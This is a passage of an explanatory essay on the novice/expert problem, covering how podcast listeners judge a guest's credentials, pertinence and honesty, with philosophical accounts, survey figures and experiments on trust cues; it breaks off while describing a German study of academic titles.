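# How audiences judge a guest's expertise when a non-specialist host interviews them on a contested technical question

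## What does a listener have to judge when a host introduces an expert?

People learn about most technical subjects from others who know more than they do, and they rarely have the training to check what they hear. They have to decide who is an expert in a field they don't know, which philosophers call the novice/expert problem. An interview adds a host, who often has no training in the subject either. The host chooses the guest, introduces them as an expert and asks the questions, and the audience forms its opinion of the guest largely from that conversation. Philosophers have asked which signs of expertise such an audience can reasonably rely on. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on the signs people do rely on, which are often different.

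In an invented interview, the host of a popular podcast is a former sports presenter with no scientific training, and the subject is whether the tiny plastic particles in drinking water make people ill. The host introduces the guest as a professor of polymer chemistry who has written a bestselling book about plastic and founded a company that makes household water filters. Over two hours the guest explains how bottles shed particles and says that the smallest ones pass from the gut into the blood, that present exposure is ten times too high, and that most toxicologists privately agree. The host, who could not have caught a mistake in any of this, then asks the guest which filter to buy.

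The host and the listener are both novices here, because neither has the specialist knowledge to judge the chemist's claims directly. Even a heart surgeon would be a novice on this question. The chemist is a putative expert, meaning someone who claims to be an expert or is presented as one, whether or not that is accurate. A cue is anything the listener uses to infer expertise, including the professorship, the calm voice and the fact that the host seems impressed. Credentials are cues that serve as visible signs of competence, such as a degree, a post, publications or an award. A good cue is closely associated with real knowledge, and not all credentials are good cues. The professorship is a better cue than the bestseller because it is evidence that other chemists thought well of the guest's chemistry, whereas the bestseller is mostly evidence of sales.

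### Knowledge, pertinence and honesty

To decide how far to believe a guest, a listener has to judge whether the guest knows the field, whether that field covers the question, and whether the guest is speaking honestly. The listener has to judge each of these separately, because a guest can do well on any two and badly on the third.

Grundmann's *Experts*, a philosophical account of what experts are and how laypeople might identify them, defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a field than most people, reasons from it better, and on that basis is competent enough in absolute terms. The definition requires absolute competence because a person can sometimes know more than the public while knowing very little. Franz Gall, the phrenologist, presumably knew more phrenology than almost anyone alive, but Grundmann denies that he was ever an expert, since nobody can competently read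 a personality from the shape of a skull.

The requirement to reason well excludes a kind of guest podcast listeners will recognise. Grundmann imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers any question Max asks. Max's beliefs about mathematics are almost always true, but Max is not an expert because Max can't work anything out. A well-read author who has spent years talking to specialists may be in a similar position. Such a guest can be well worth hearing, and may explain the subject better than the specialists would, but has little to reason from if the host asks something the specialists never covered.

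The host introduces the guest by reputation, and the listener has to judge the guest's competence from that. Grundmann notes that the two can differ, as they do for charlatans and unrecognised geniuses. Philosophers disagree about which tests a novice can use to make this judgement.

Pertinence is the match between a person's expertise and the question under discussion. A professor of polymer chemistry very probably knows how plastic breaks down, but that expertise counts for much less on whether swallowed particles cause disease, which is a question for toxicologists and epidemiologists. Nothing in the conversation marks the guest's move from one question to the other, because the guest's voice and confidence stay the same.

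Some evidence suggests that novices can judge pertinence if they attend to it. Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm, of the University of Münster, gave 98 undergraduates texts adapted from scientific articles, asked how much experts from various disciplines would have contributed to them, and compared the answers with publication data. WAMC's *We may not need an electorate of scientists* (2016) reported that the students matched topics to experts quite well without any special scientific knowledge, and that even elementary-school children have a fair idea of which experts know what. The students had an easier task than a podcast listener, though, because they could compare a written text with a list of disciplines. A listener may hear only a brief description of the guest, such as "founder and bestselling author", and the topic may change every ten minutes.

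Listeners also have to judge a guest's honesty, because a real expert speaking on exactly the right subject can still mislead. Grundmann distinguishes between having expertise and using it to make a particular judgment, which may instead come from a financial interest or a bias. The filter company gives the chemist a reason to find tap water dangerous. The claim may still be true, and a chemist who sincerely believed it might well start such a company. Grundmann nevertheless advises laypeople not to follow the lead of anyone who shows signs of dishonesty, bias or a vested interest, even if that person generally has the relevant expertise. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many knowledgeable people, because in many applied fields a good share of those who know the subject have earned money from it. When a guest discloses an interest, it seems better to look for a second opinion than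 to disregard what the guest said.

Psychologists treat these judgments together under the name of epistemic trustworthiness, which means being worth believing. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, built a questionnaire to measure how laypeople rate experts they come across online. They collected answers from one group of 237 people and another of 345, and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. The answers fell into three groups:

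- competence (their own label is "expertise"), which is knowledge and ability in the field;
- integrity, which is keeping to the standards of science;
- benevolence, which is having good intentions towards other people.

In a further experiment with 137 people, all three ratings responded when the researchers varied the characteristics of the source.

Competence covers two of the listener's three judgments, knowledge of the field and pertinence, so a questionnaire score may not show which one the listener had in mind. Integrity and benevolence both belong to the third judgment, honesty, but an expert can have one without the other. Leaving out the studies that found no harm would be a failure of integrity on the chemist's part. If the chemist instead reports every study fairly but recommends a filter that most households do not need, only the chemist's benevolence is in doubt.

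Ordinary respondents do seem to judge the parts of trustworthiness separately. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, people gave scientists an average of 4.02 out of 5 for competence but only 3.62 for trustworthiness overall. The overall score combines competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, so people must have rated some of the other qualities well below competence. Openness includes being open to feedback, according to the companion data paper, *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*. These ratings concern scientists in general, and a listener may well think differently of a particular guest. Still, they suggest that an audience can accept that a guest is clever and well trained but still doubt the guest's motives.

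### When is a technical question contested?

A technical question is one that takes specialist evidence or methods to answer. It is contested when people with the relevant expertise give different answers. Suppose some toxicologists think the animal studies show that the particles endanger people, while others think nobody has measured human exposure well enough to conclude anything. The chemist's critics then know as much as the chemist's allies, so even a listener who judged the guest's competence perfectly would not have an answer. The listener would still have to judge which of several real experts is more likely to be right, which Grundmann calls the novice/2 experts problem. After hearing one interview with one of them, a listener would reasonably come away familiar with a respectable position but still have a fair amount of doubt.

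Other disputes exist mainly in public. Nearly all the specialists agree, and a programme, a company or a campaign finds somebody who disagrees. The dissenter may be an outsider or one of the field's few holdouts, and may be entirely sincere. Grundmann gives the example of climate change, where he advises siding against the sceptics and with climate scientists, who widely agree that human carbon dioxide emissions are a significant cause. A guest's credentials matter much less in such a case, because the listener can weigh them against the view of the rest of the field.

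Listeners can't easily tell real division from a staged dispute within a single interview, because in both cases they hear one person mention that others disagree. Guests also benefit from describing expert opinion in their own favour. A lone dissenter gains by calling the field divided, while a partisan in a field that really is divided has reason to call the matter settled. The chemist called it settled in passing, with the remark about what toxicologists privately think. The listener therefore depends on the guest for both the claim and an account of who else believes it.

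Many questions are also part settled and part open. Specialists might agree that the particles are in the water, disagree mildly about how many reach the blood, and disagree completely about what happens next. A guest who talks for an hour about the settled part earns the audience's trust, and can then rely on that trust when discussing the open part without anyone noticing the change.

### How a long podcast interview differs

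The format determines how much help the listener gets in judging the guest. Before a short news interview, a producer has usually chosen and briefed the guest. The interviewer is a journalist who works under an employer's rules and is expected to put the other side's case, even without understanding it deeply. On a panel, a toxicologist can object that a chemist has the dose wrong. The typical long podcast interview has one guest and no opponent, and it is published nearly whole. Many shows have no editorial staff, so the host books the guest, prepares the questions and decides whether the result is fit to publish. But news organisations make podcasts with researchers and editors, and some independent hosts prepare for weeks.

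*Most Top-Ranked Podcasts Bring On Guests* (2024), a study by the US polling and research organisation Pew Research Center, covered 434 leading American podcasts. It found that 76% had at least one guest during 2022, but only 5% had guests in at least 90% of their episodes. The study counted 10,996 guest appearances in 7,423 episodes, or about one and a half per episode, so at least half of the episodes with guests had only one. These figures don't show how many guests appeared as experts. More than half of entertainment podcasts regularly had guests, and many of those guests were presumably there to entertain.

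A two-hour interview lets a guest set out an argument in full and gives an attentive listener more chances to notice when a late answer contradicts an early one. It also lets the guest cover more subjects. By the second hour the chemist may be talking about cancer rates and food regulation, and the host's introduction still lends credibility to all of it. Johnson and McCall (2025), in *Trust in Pod*, quote a description of the interviews of Joe Rogan, one of the best-known podcast hosts, as putting guests at ease so that they share ideas they might not share elsewhere. Being at ease may make a guest more candid, but it may also just make the guest sound more authoritative. Experimenters have measured ways in which the host's behaviour affects the audience's verdict.

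### How many people listen, and how far they trust what they hear

The best current figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults in late August 2026, reported in Atske (2026), *News Platform Fact Sheet*. Pew found that 32% of adults get news from podcasts at least sometimes, 10% of them often. That is about half the share who get news from television (63%). The podcast figure rose from 22% in 2020 to 32% in 2025, according to Pew's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, so growth seems to have paused since then.

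The audience for podcasts of all kinds is larger. In the 2025 survey, 54% of adults had listened to one in the past year, including 67% of those under 30 and 33% of those 65 or over. Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* reports a finding by the audience research firm Edison Research that podcasts took 40% of Americans' spoken-word listening time in 2025, against 39% for talk radio, and led for the first time. The audience for expert interviews probably lies between the news figure and the total, because someone who hears two hours about plastic in the water may well not think of it as news, and so may not mention it when a pollster asks about news.

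On trust, the 2025 survey asked people who get news from podcasts to compare it with news from other sources.

| Trust news from podcasts... | All | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than other news | 23% | 31% | 15% |
| about the same | 53% | 50% | 56% |
| less than other news | 23% | 18% | 28% |

Listeners were apparently more favourable a few years earlier. Axios' *Americans mostly believe news they hear on podcasts* (2023) reported that, in a Pew survey, 31% trusted podcast news more than other news, 15% trusted it less, and 87% expected the news they heard on podcasts to be mostly accurate. The two surveys may have defined podcast news listeners slightly differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

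Listeners also seem to trust some kinds of show more than others. Johnson and McCall surveyed 1,102 people in the summer of 2024. About 65% of those who listened to news podcasts agreed that the news on them was trustworthy. Just under 40% of respondents said the same about news on comedy, history, true crime and other non-news podcasts. The researchers recruited mainly through fan groups on Facebook and Reddit and asked only news-podcast listeners about news podcasts, so some of the gap may reflect who answered. Long interviews with technical experts often appear on general-interest shows of the kind that drew the lower figure.

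These questions are all about the news on podcasts, not the guests. A listener can be wary of podcasts in general and still believe a professor interviewed on one.

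## Can someone who lacks the knowledge tell who has it?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers of 1985 and 1991 that laypeople who rely on an expert trust blindly, because they lack the expert's reasons and are badly placed to assess them. They may still gain knowledge, but only if they happen to have trusted the right person.

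Most philosophers who have worked on the problem since then are less pessimistic, and much of their work starts from Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman agreed that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a claim, but the novice may have separate reasons to think the expert has good ones. For a listener who can't follow any polymer chemistry, the guest's professorship is one such reason.

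### Which statements can a novice check?

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which only people with the specialist knowledge can judge, and exoteric statements, which a novice can judge too. Esoteric statements need not contain technical terms, so a guest who avoids jargon is easier to follow, but listeners still can't check the guest's esoteric claims. For example, anyone can understand the chemist's claim that present exposure to plastic particles is ten times too high, but hardly any listener can tell whether it is true.

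The chemist also makes exoteric statements, such as having founded a company that sells filters. Listeners can look these up, but the case for danger does not rest on them. Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a large part of any expert's argument. Even a novice who accepted all of them would struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only someone who can do the astronomy knows whether it is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up.

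Goldman then lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rival experts:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other putative experts;
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the appraisals behind formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records, meaning how often their past checkable claims turned out right.

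Goldman had in mind a novice who hears from both rivals. An interview with a single guest gives the listener much less of this evidence, and what there is often comes only from the guest.

### How well the guest argues

Suppose two experts debate, and one answers every objection while the other answers none. A novice can notice this without understanding the answers. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority and counts it as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first expert knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give them without having the knowledge.

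In the microplastics interview, the chemist faces no rival and the host can't judge the answers, so the audience can judge the chemist only by fluency, the evidence Goldman trusted least. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that a good coach would train a guest to respond confidently to every objection, even those the guest can't really answer. Grundmann gives skill in argument no substantial weight, since a quack may argue as well as an expert or better. He is equally doubtful about skill in teaching, which podcast guests often have too, because people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy.

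Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a narrower test that is harder to pass by being charming: whether a speaker keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. In her example, a person who denies evolution says there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can still see that this is no reply. Anderson admits that a false answer can pass the test if it has the form of a rational response, as it would have if the denier had said that two of the animals were reptiles.

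An audience can apply Anderson's test to an interview only if someone raises a serious objection. A non-specialist host can do this by reading out what a named critic has published, and can then notice whether the guest addresses it.

### What other experts think

Goldman's next two sources of evidence both rely on other specialists. A novice can ask how many of them agree with the guest's view, or what they think of the guest's ability. Credentials help answer the second question, because specialists award a degree when they are satisfied that a student has mastered the field's methods and basic facts.

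Credentials are the easiest evidence for an audience to get, because the host reads them out at the start. But the host seldom explains how hard they were to earn. Guerrero describes rating schemes that call everyone excellent, or everyone who pays, and professional bodies that rarely expel anyone. Grundmann adds that credentials and awards mainly reflect past competence, and some distinguished scientists later adopt crackpot theories. For example, the virologist Peter Duesberg came to deny that HIV causes AIDS.

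An interview gives listeners much less evidence of whether other experts agree with the guest. The chemist's remark about what toxicologists privately think is almost impossible to check. Even if it were true, listeners would need to know how those toxicologists formed their opinion before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

### When does another believer count?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who learns that all thousand followers accept a claim has no more reason to accept it than if the guru alone had asserted it.

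The argument can be put in terms of conditional probabilities. Let H be the guest's claim, X the fact that the guest believes it, and Y the fact that a colleague believes it too. How far the guest's belief should move a listener depends on how much likelier that belief is if the claim is true than if it is false:

P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)

If the ratio is 3, hearing the guest triples the odds that the claim is true. When the listener then learns that the colleague agrees, the odds go up by a further factor:

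P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)

Both parts of this second ratio are conditional on the guest believing the claim. A blind follower is then certain to believe it too, whether it is true or false, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds don't change.

Like a blind follower, a colleague who sides with the guest 80% of the time, or only 40%, adds no evidence if the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The colleague's agreement counts as extra evidence only if the colleague had some chance of rejecting the claim in cases where the guest has wrongly accepted it. A colleague who ran a separate experiment would have that chance. So would one who heard the guest's reasons, looked for faults the guest had not considered, and found none that were serious.

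Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists are independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence, because scientists have reason to criticise one another. When nearly all of them agree, the novice has good grounds for siding with them. When opinion is more evenly divided, a simple majority is a poor guide, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

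David Coady objected in 2006 that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He argued that the formal argument depends on an assumption Goldman was not entitled to make, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Coady gave a qualified defence of siding with the majority. But he also thought Goldman was close to an important truth about what economists call information cascades. In a cascade, people copy those who chose before them and ignore what they know themselves, so a large crowd's agreement may rest on a few early judgments.

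*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of this dispute, notes that the independence principle is hard to reconcile with how science works. Scientists constantly build on each other's results, so if dependence made agreement worthless, a scientific consensus might be worth very little. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady and argued that even an opinion that depends completely on someone else's can add support.

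Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's point with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad copied without thinking, his answer adds nothing to Beth's. But if he first checked that Beth was good at logic, his copying gives someone who was unsure about Beth evidence that she is reliable.

Barnett accepts this but defends a version of the independence principle, in which the test is whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. If it was certain in advance that two people would agree, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's belief alone. In another of Barnett's examples, one person tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others go by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the two methods disagree about a chicken, an onlooker should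 think either answer equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method.

Barnett's test seems to reconcile most of what the two sides want. An observer who finds out that Chad chose to copy Beth learns something about Beth, but once the observer knows that Chad always copies her, further agreement between them adds no information. But listeners rarely know who is copying whom, so a large majority of specialists usually deserves some extra weight, as Coady thought.

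The same reasoning applies to hosts. If ten hosts invite the chemist because each heard the chemist on another show, the ten invitations are little better evidence of expertise than one. An invitation from a host who investigates guests and rejects many is better evidence, even if that host knows no chemistry.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40% of the guests whom hosts introduce as experts really are experts. Suppose also that 90% of the real experts and 45% of the false ones hold a certain title, such as professor, and that specialists who have examined a guest's work endorse 60% of the real experts and 10% of the false ones. These endorsement rates are the same for guests with and without the title. The table shows the results for 1,000 guests.

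| Guests | Real experts | False experts | Share who are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guests | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| With the title | 360 | 270 | 57% |
| With the title and an independent endorsement | 216 | 27 | 89% |
| With the title and an honour that everyone with the title receives | 360 | 270 | 57% |

The title is twice as common among real experts as among false ones, so it doubles the odds that a guest is a real expert. The endorsement is six times as common, so it multiplies the odds by six. An honour that comes automatically with the title doesn't change the odds any further, however impressive it sounds in an introduction. An endorsement from a friend who praises 60% of titled guests regardless of ability wouldn't change them either. It would leave 216 real experts and 162 false ones, so 57% would be real, the same share as with the title alone.

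A missing endorsement is also evidence. Of the guests with the title but no endorsement, 144 are real experts and 243 are not, so the share of real experts falls to 37%, slightly below where it started. A listener can draw this conclusion only after looking for an endorsement, since the host may not mention one that exists.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which reflects how carefully the host chooses guests. If only 10% of a show's supposed experts were real, the title and the independent endorsement together would raise the chance that a guest is an expert to just 57%. In practice, listeners don't know any of these percentages and can at most ask which cues a false expert would find hard to get. The 89% is also only the chance that the guest is an expert, and an expert can still be wrong.

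### Guests who want something

Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. In 1999, Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined research on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, since companies may choose to fund the studies most likely to turn out well. But knowing who paid for a study would still have helped a reader predict its conclusion.

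Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to find out about. A bias that affects a whole field is much harder to spot, for example when its researchers exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. In that case, asking others in the field for a second opinion won't help.

Guerrero thinks that earlier writers underestimated the problem of motive. In what he calls strategic expertise contexts, one person knows far more than the other, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. His examples include doctors with patients and mechanics with car owners. An interview with someone promoting a book or a company fits the description well. Guerrero argues that in such settings the expert's word alone is not enough to justify belief, and the listener needs some independent evidence about the speaker.

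That evidence has to address expertise and honesty, but Guerrero also asks whether the person is more expert than a rival and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Credentials help answer the questions about expertise but reveal very little about honesty.

An interview may disclose a guest's interests without presenting them as a possible source of bias. In the microplastics interview, the host mentioned the filter company along with the professorship and the bestseller, so a conflict of interest came across as another achievement. According to Guerrero, even a frank disclosure has limited value, because nearly all experts have something to gain, if only reputation, and listeners often know about the interest already. Listeners can assume that someone who sells filters wants people to buy them, but they don't know how far that has affected the guest's reading of the evidence.

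Guerrero therefore proposes a public database of experts. It would list their credentials, their record of successes and failures, and any evidence of dishonesty, and others could dispute the entries. Journalists could pick experts from it at random, or ask a hundred of them the same question to see how their opinions divide. Guerrero acknowledges that the plan would need a neutral body to run it and funding that did not corrupt it. It would still avoid one weakness of the ordinary interview, in which the host picks a single guest and listeners can't tell how unusual that guest's views are.

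### Track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can't judge an expert's prediction when the expert makes it, but they can often see later whether it came true. They can also see whether a repaired car runs. A long run of successes is unlikely to be luck when each question had many possible answers, as when a doctor picks remedies that work from tens of thousands of medicines.

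Novices can then extend their trust from people with proven records to the students those people train, who probably have some of the same ability. They can also treat a proven expert's endorsement of a colleague as evidence about that colleague. A novice may therefore have good grounds for trusting an astronomer without ever having checked that astronomer's predictions. Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally know the records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to look up an expert witness's past.

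Podcast listeners who look up a guest's record may not find much. During the interview they hear about it mainly from the guest, who has an incentive to recall the successes. Guerrero finds the public information about most experts patchy, unreliable and often produced by the experts' own efforts to manage their image. Some fields are too young to have a record, which is one difficulty with forecasts about AI. Grundmann notes that biology, history, mathematics and philosophy do not generally make predictions of this kind, and that when laboratory scientists confirm a prediction, laypeople often can't understand the result. The chemist's claims about health would take many years to test, and a listener would need a specialist to explain the results.

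Huang shows in *Track Records* that problems can arise even when everyone's record is complete, accurate and public. She built a computer model in which a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. At each step, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, some more accurately than others. Everyone can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far.

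In one version, the scientists rank each other by track record but form their opinions only from their own tosses. Over 100 steps, respect comes to match accuracy quite closely, so an outsider could safely trust the most respected scientists. In another version, the scientists also move their opinions towards those of colleagues with the best records. Over 600 runs, the community becomes less accurate on average, and respect becomes a much weaker guide to who is right.

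According to Huang, some scientists have good early records because they were lucky. Others copy them, including their mistakes, and opinions become so similar that later results can hardly separate the good scientists from the rest. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone. It improved less when half of them chose their advisers at random, because some of those advisers were poor.

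The model simplifies how scientists judge each other, and it doesn't show how often this happens in real fields. Huang also discusses a more optimistic model, by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists slowly learn whom to consult and the most reliable ones become everyone else's sources. Her result is still a reason to be cautious about a guest whose fame rests on one early success. If colleagues and hosts have deferred to that guest ever since, the guest's current reputation may be little better evidence of expertise than the early success alone.

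### Could anyone with a web browser do it?

Anderson is the most optimistic of these writers. Her criteria are meant for someone with a high-school education and access to the web, and she ranks people's expertise on a scientific question in eight steps, from lowest to highest:

1. laypeople;
2. people with a science degree or a professional qualification in a distant applied field;
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field;
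4. scientists from another field with relevant skills, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics;
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field;
6. scientists who regularly publish research in the field;
7. scientists whose current work other experts in the field use and cite;
8. leaders of the field.

Laypeople should give testimony more weight the higher the speaker is on this scale, with the steepest increase over the last three steps. A person's place on it depends on the question. The chemist may be at the seventh or eighth step on how plastic breaks down, but is at the third, or perhaps the fourth, on whether swallowed particles cause disease. A host who introduces the chemist only as "professor" doesn't tell the audience about this difference.

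Anderson adds criteria for honesty and for responsibility towards other researchers. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, misleading use of statistics, avoiding peer review, and taking a theory to the press before making the case to experts. Finally, she says laypeople should look for a consensus in reviews of the research, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies. She recommends accepting a consensus despite a few dissenters, and suspending judgment if there is none.

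Anderson tried the criteria on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple web search and the prominent links from them. She found a survey in which 75% of scientific papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. The test shows that the method can work when the consensus is overwhelming and already documented. It is less informative about questions such as microplastics, on which a beginner might find a few conflicting reviews and no survey of experts. Nearly all of the information also comes from outside the interview, so the method requires the listener to consult independent sources, a practice called lateral reading.

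Grundmann points out that relying on consensus is circular, because a novice has to know who the experts are before counting their opinions. He suggests starting with members of the scientific community, on the grounds that science generally selects competent people, and then looking for agreement among them. This is only a presumption, and novices should drop it if they learn that a field has excluded dissenters or tolerated fraud, as happened with race theory in Nazi Germany.

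### Should novices give up trying?

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices can't use any of these criteria well enough to settle the disputes where they most need help. In long-running controversies, both sides have fluent speakers and impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported industry campaigns that cast doubt on established science. Opponents of the COVID vaccines could point to Robert Malone, who presents himself as the inventor of the technology behind some of those vaccines.

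The other criteria have similar problems. Dissenters attribute a consensus to groupthink, and a novice needs specialist knowledge to judge whether they are right, because the answer depends on how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Dissenters also accuse mainstream scientists of protecting their grants. Experts may even disagree about what counts as success in a track record. Epidemiologists and economists, for example, still dispute whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm. Levy suspects that track records have already settled most of the disputes they can settle.

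Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside their field, and they generally regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides between rival experts is doing much the same thing with even less training. People use credentials, consensus and similar cues only to extend trust they already have. If one person trusts the major universities and another trusts a rival set of institutions, they will follow the same procedure, equally carefully, and reach opposite conclusions about a professor from a major university.

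This is a serious objection to Anderson's claim that the task is easy, but it doesn't show that novices can't judge expertise at all. Levy agrees that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony and that people can gain knowledge by trusting experts. The argument applies mainly to disputes in which both sides have well-qualified supporters, and many doubtful guests are easier to detect. A listener who learns that a guest's doctorate came from an institution that sells them has good reason to doubt the guest without settling any scientific question. Levy thinks that even judging whether a guest is outside their field takes expertise, and this may be true in climate science, which draws on many disciplines. But the students in Bromme and Thomm's experiment matched topics to disciplines quite well, so novices can apparently manage the simpler cases.

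Extending trust is still useful. In the invented example, the endorsement raised the chance that the guest was an expert from 57% to 89%, even though the listener took the endorser's competence on trust. Goldman's account of track records also partly supports the trust people start with, because anyone can see that eclipses happen when predicted and that spacecraft have reached the moon. That support is much stronger for astronomy and engineering than for fields whose results laypeople never see directly. It seems that novices can often recognise a false expert and sometimes a real one, but usually can't tell which of two real experts is right.

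Levy would rather improve the cues than train novices to read them. He wants reliable sources to reach more people and real experts to be easier to see than charlatans. Levy says most Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers never check an expert's record. They rely on a caption or a spoken introduction and trust the outlet to have chosen someone suitable, which he considers a rational response to the little information they have. If he is right, people who believe a badly chosen guest have not necessarily reasoned badly, and much of the responsibility lies with whoever chose and introduced the guest.

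## Which credentials do audiences respond to?

A spoken introduction has room for only a few facts about a guest. The host may mention a university, a prize, a bestseller or a large online following, and some of these reveal much more than others about what the guest knows. Experiments with written descriptions suggest that people give more weight to the more informative credentials. Many people also notice when an expert is clearly from the wrong field, but learning that an expert has a vested interest does little to change what they believe.

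### What people look for in an expert

The most detailed figures come from Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*. In October 2024 they asked 208 US adults, about a third each liberal, moderate and conservative, to imagine working out who was an expert on a topic. Each person considered three of six topics (abortion, homelessness, police brutality, nutrition, skincare and stock investments) and rated how relevant 18 facts about a supposed expert would be, from degrees and awards to height and looks.

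People gave the highest ratings to broad factors such as personal experience, intelligence, moral character, financial incentives and public reputation. Years of education, a relevant degree and recognition from peers came next. A few ratings depended on the topic. An expert's wealth mattered only for stock investments, gender only for abortion and looks only for skincare.

People don't always know what influences them, so Güngör and colleagues then tested the cues directly. They gave a new sample of 498 adults short biographies of six invented experts, one for each topic. Each biography contained seven facts, and the researchers randomly chose one of two versions of each fact. For example, the expert might be a man or a woman, and might have studied at an Ivy League university or a little-known one such as Mayville State. So an expert could have a relevant degree but no standing among colleagues,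 or the reverse.

The researchers randomised each fact in the biographies separately, a design called a conjoint experiment. As a result, biographies with a relevant degree were on average the same in every other respect as those without one. Any difference in trust between the two sets therefore measures the effect of the degree alone. Trust is the average of four ratings, including whether the person is an expert on the topic and whether the reader would trust their opinion.

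The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings are spread. The last column shows the share of ratings that an average expert would exceed after gaining the credential, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. Without the credential, the share would be 50%.

| Fact in the biography | Increase in trust (standard deviations) | Share of ratings exceeded |
|---|---|---|
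| Longer research on the topic | 0.54 | 71% |
| Relevant degree | 0.53 | 70% |
| Recognition from peers | 0.41 | 66% |
| Personal experience of the topic | 0.16 | 56% |
| Ivy League degree | 0.11 | 54% |
| Many social media followers | 0.09 | 54% |

The three cues with the largest effects are the ones philosophers would recommend. If the effects simply add up, personal experience, an Ivy League degree and a large following together raise readers' trust by 0.36 standard deviations, less than recognition from peers does alone. An introduction made up entirely of poor cues would still have helped a guest a little.

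Güngör and colleagues see considerable overlap between the facts people said mattered and those that affected their trust. That seems fair for degrees and peer recognition but less so for personal experience, which people had rated among the most relevant facts even though it raised trust less than a third as much as a relevant degree. Stock investments were an exception, since being a self-made multimillionaire helped someone presented as a stock expert as much as having a degree in finance rather than classics. Wealth is some evidence of investing skill, though it can also come from a single lucky bet.

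### How one credential improves the impression of the others

The participants also rated each expert on individual facts in the biography, such as how long the person had studied the topic and how prestigious their university was. Güngör and colleagues had randomised these facts independently, but changing one also affected the ratings of others, an effect they call spillover. When the expert had a relevant degree, participants thought that the person had studied the topic for longer, attended a more prestigious university and received more public recognition, whatever the biography said about those things.

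Some spillover is reasonable. Someone with many publications and awards is probably better known to the public, and a reader with no other information may as well assume so. But these readers had other information, and a relevant degree does not make Mayville State a more prestigious university. The researchers suggest that people form a general impression of the expert that influences their specific judgments, as in the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a person who is good in one way is good in others.

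Spillover can lead a listener to count the same evidence twice. In the invented example of 1,000 guests, a listener who hears only the title but assumes the guest must also have an independent endorsement will be about 89% confident that the guest is a real expert, when the title alone justifies only 57%. The listener makes this error even though the host has said nothing false.

Audiences may also infer that a guest's credentials are relevant to the topic when they are not. Someone who hears that a guest discussing microplastics is a professor and a bestselling author may assume that the guest has spent years studying how microplastics affect health. The host would have to say what the guest has not studied to correct that impression, and hosts rarely do this in introductions.

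### Titles and familiar faces

An academic title may matter less when the audience already knows the person. Nowak (2025), in *Scientists in the Public Spotlight*, describes an experiment, run with Nicole Krämer, in which 306 German adults read social media posts about COVID-19. Each participant saw posts from two scientists who had often appeared in the German media and two invented people with computer-generated faces. Some participants saw the title "Prof. Dr." before all four names, and the rest saw no titles. Participants rated each person's expertise, integrity and benevolence on the questionnaire that Hendriks and colleagues developed.

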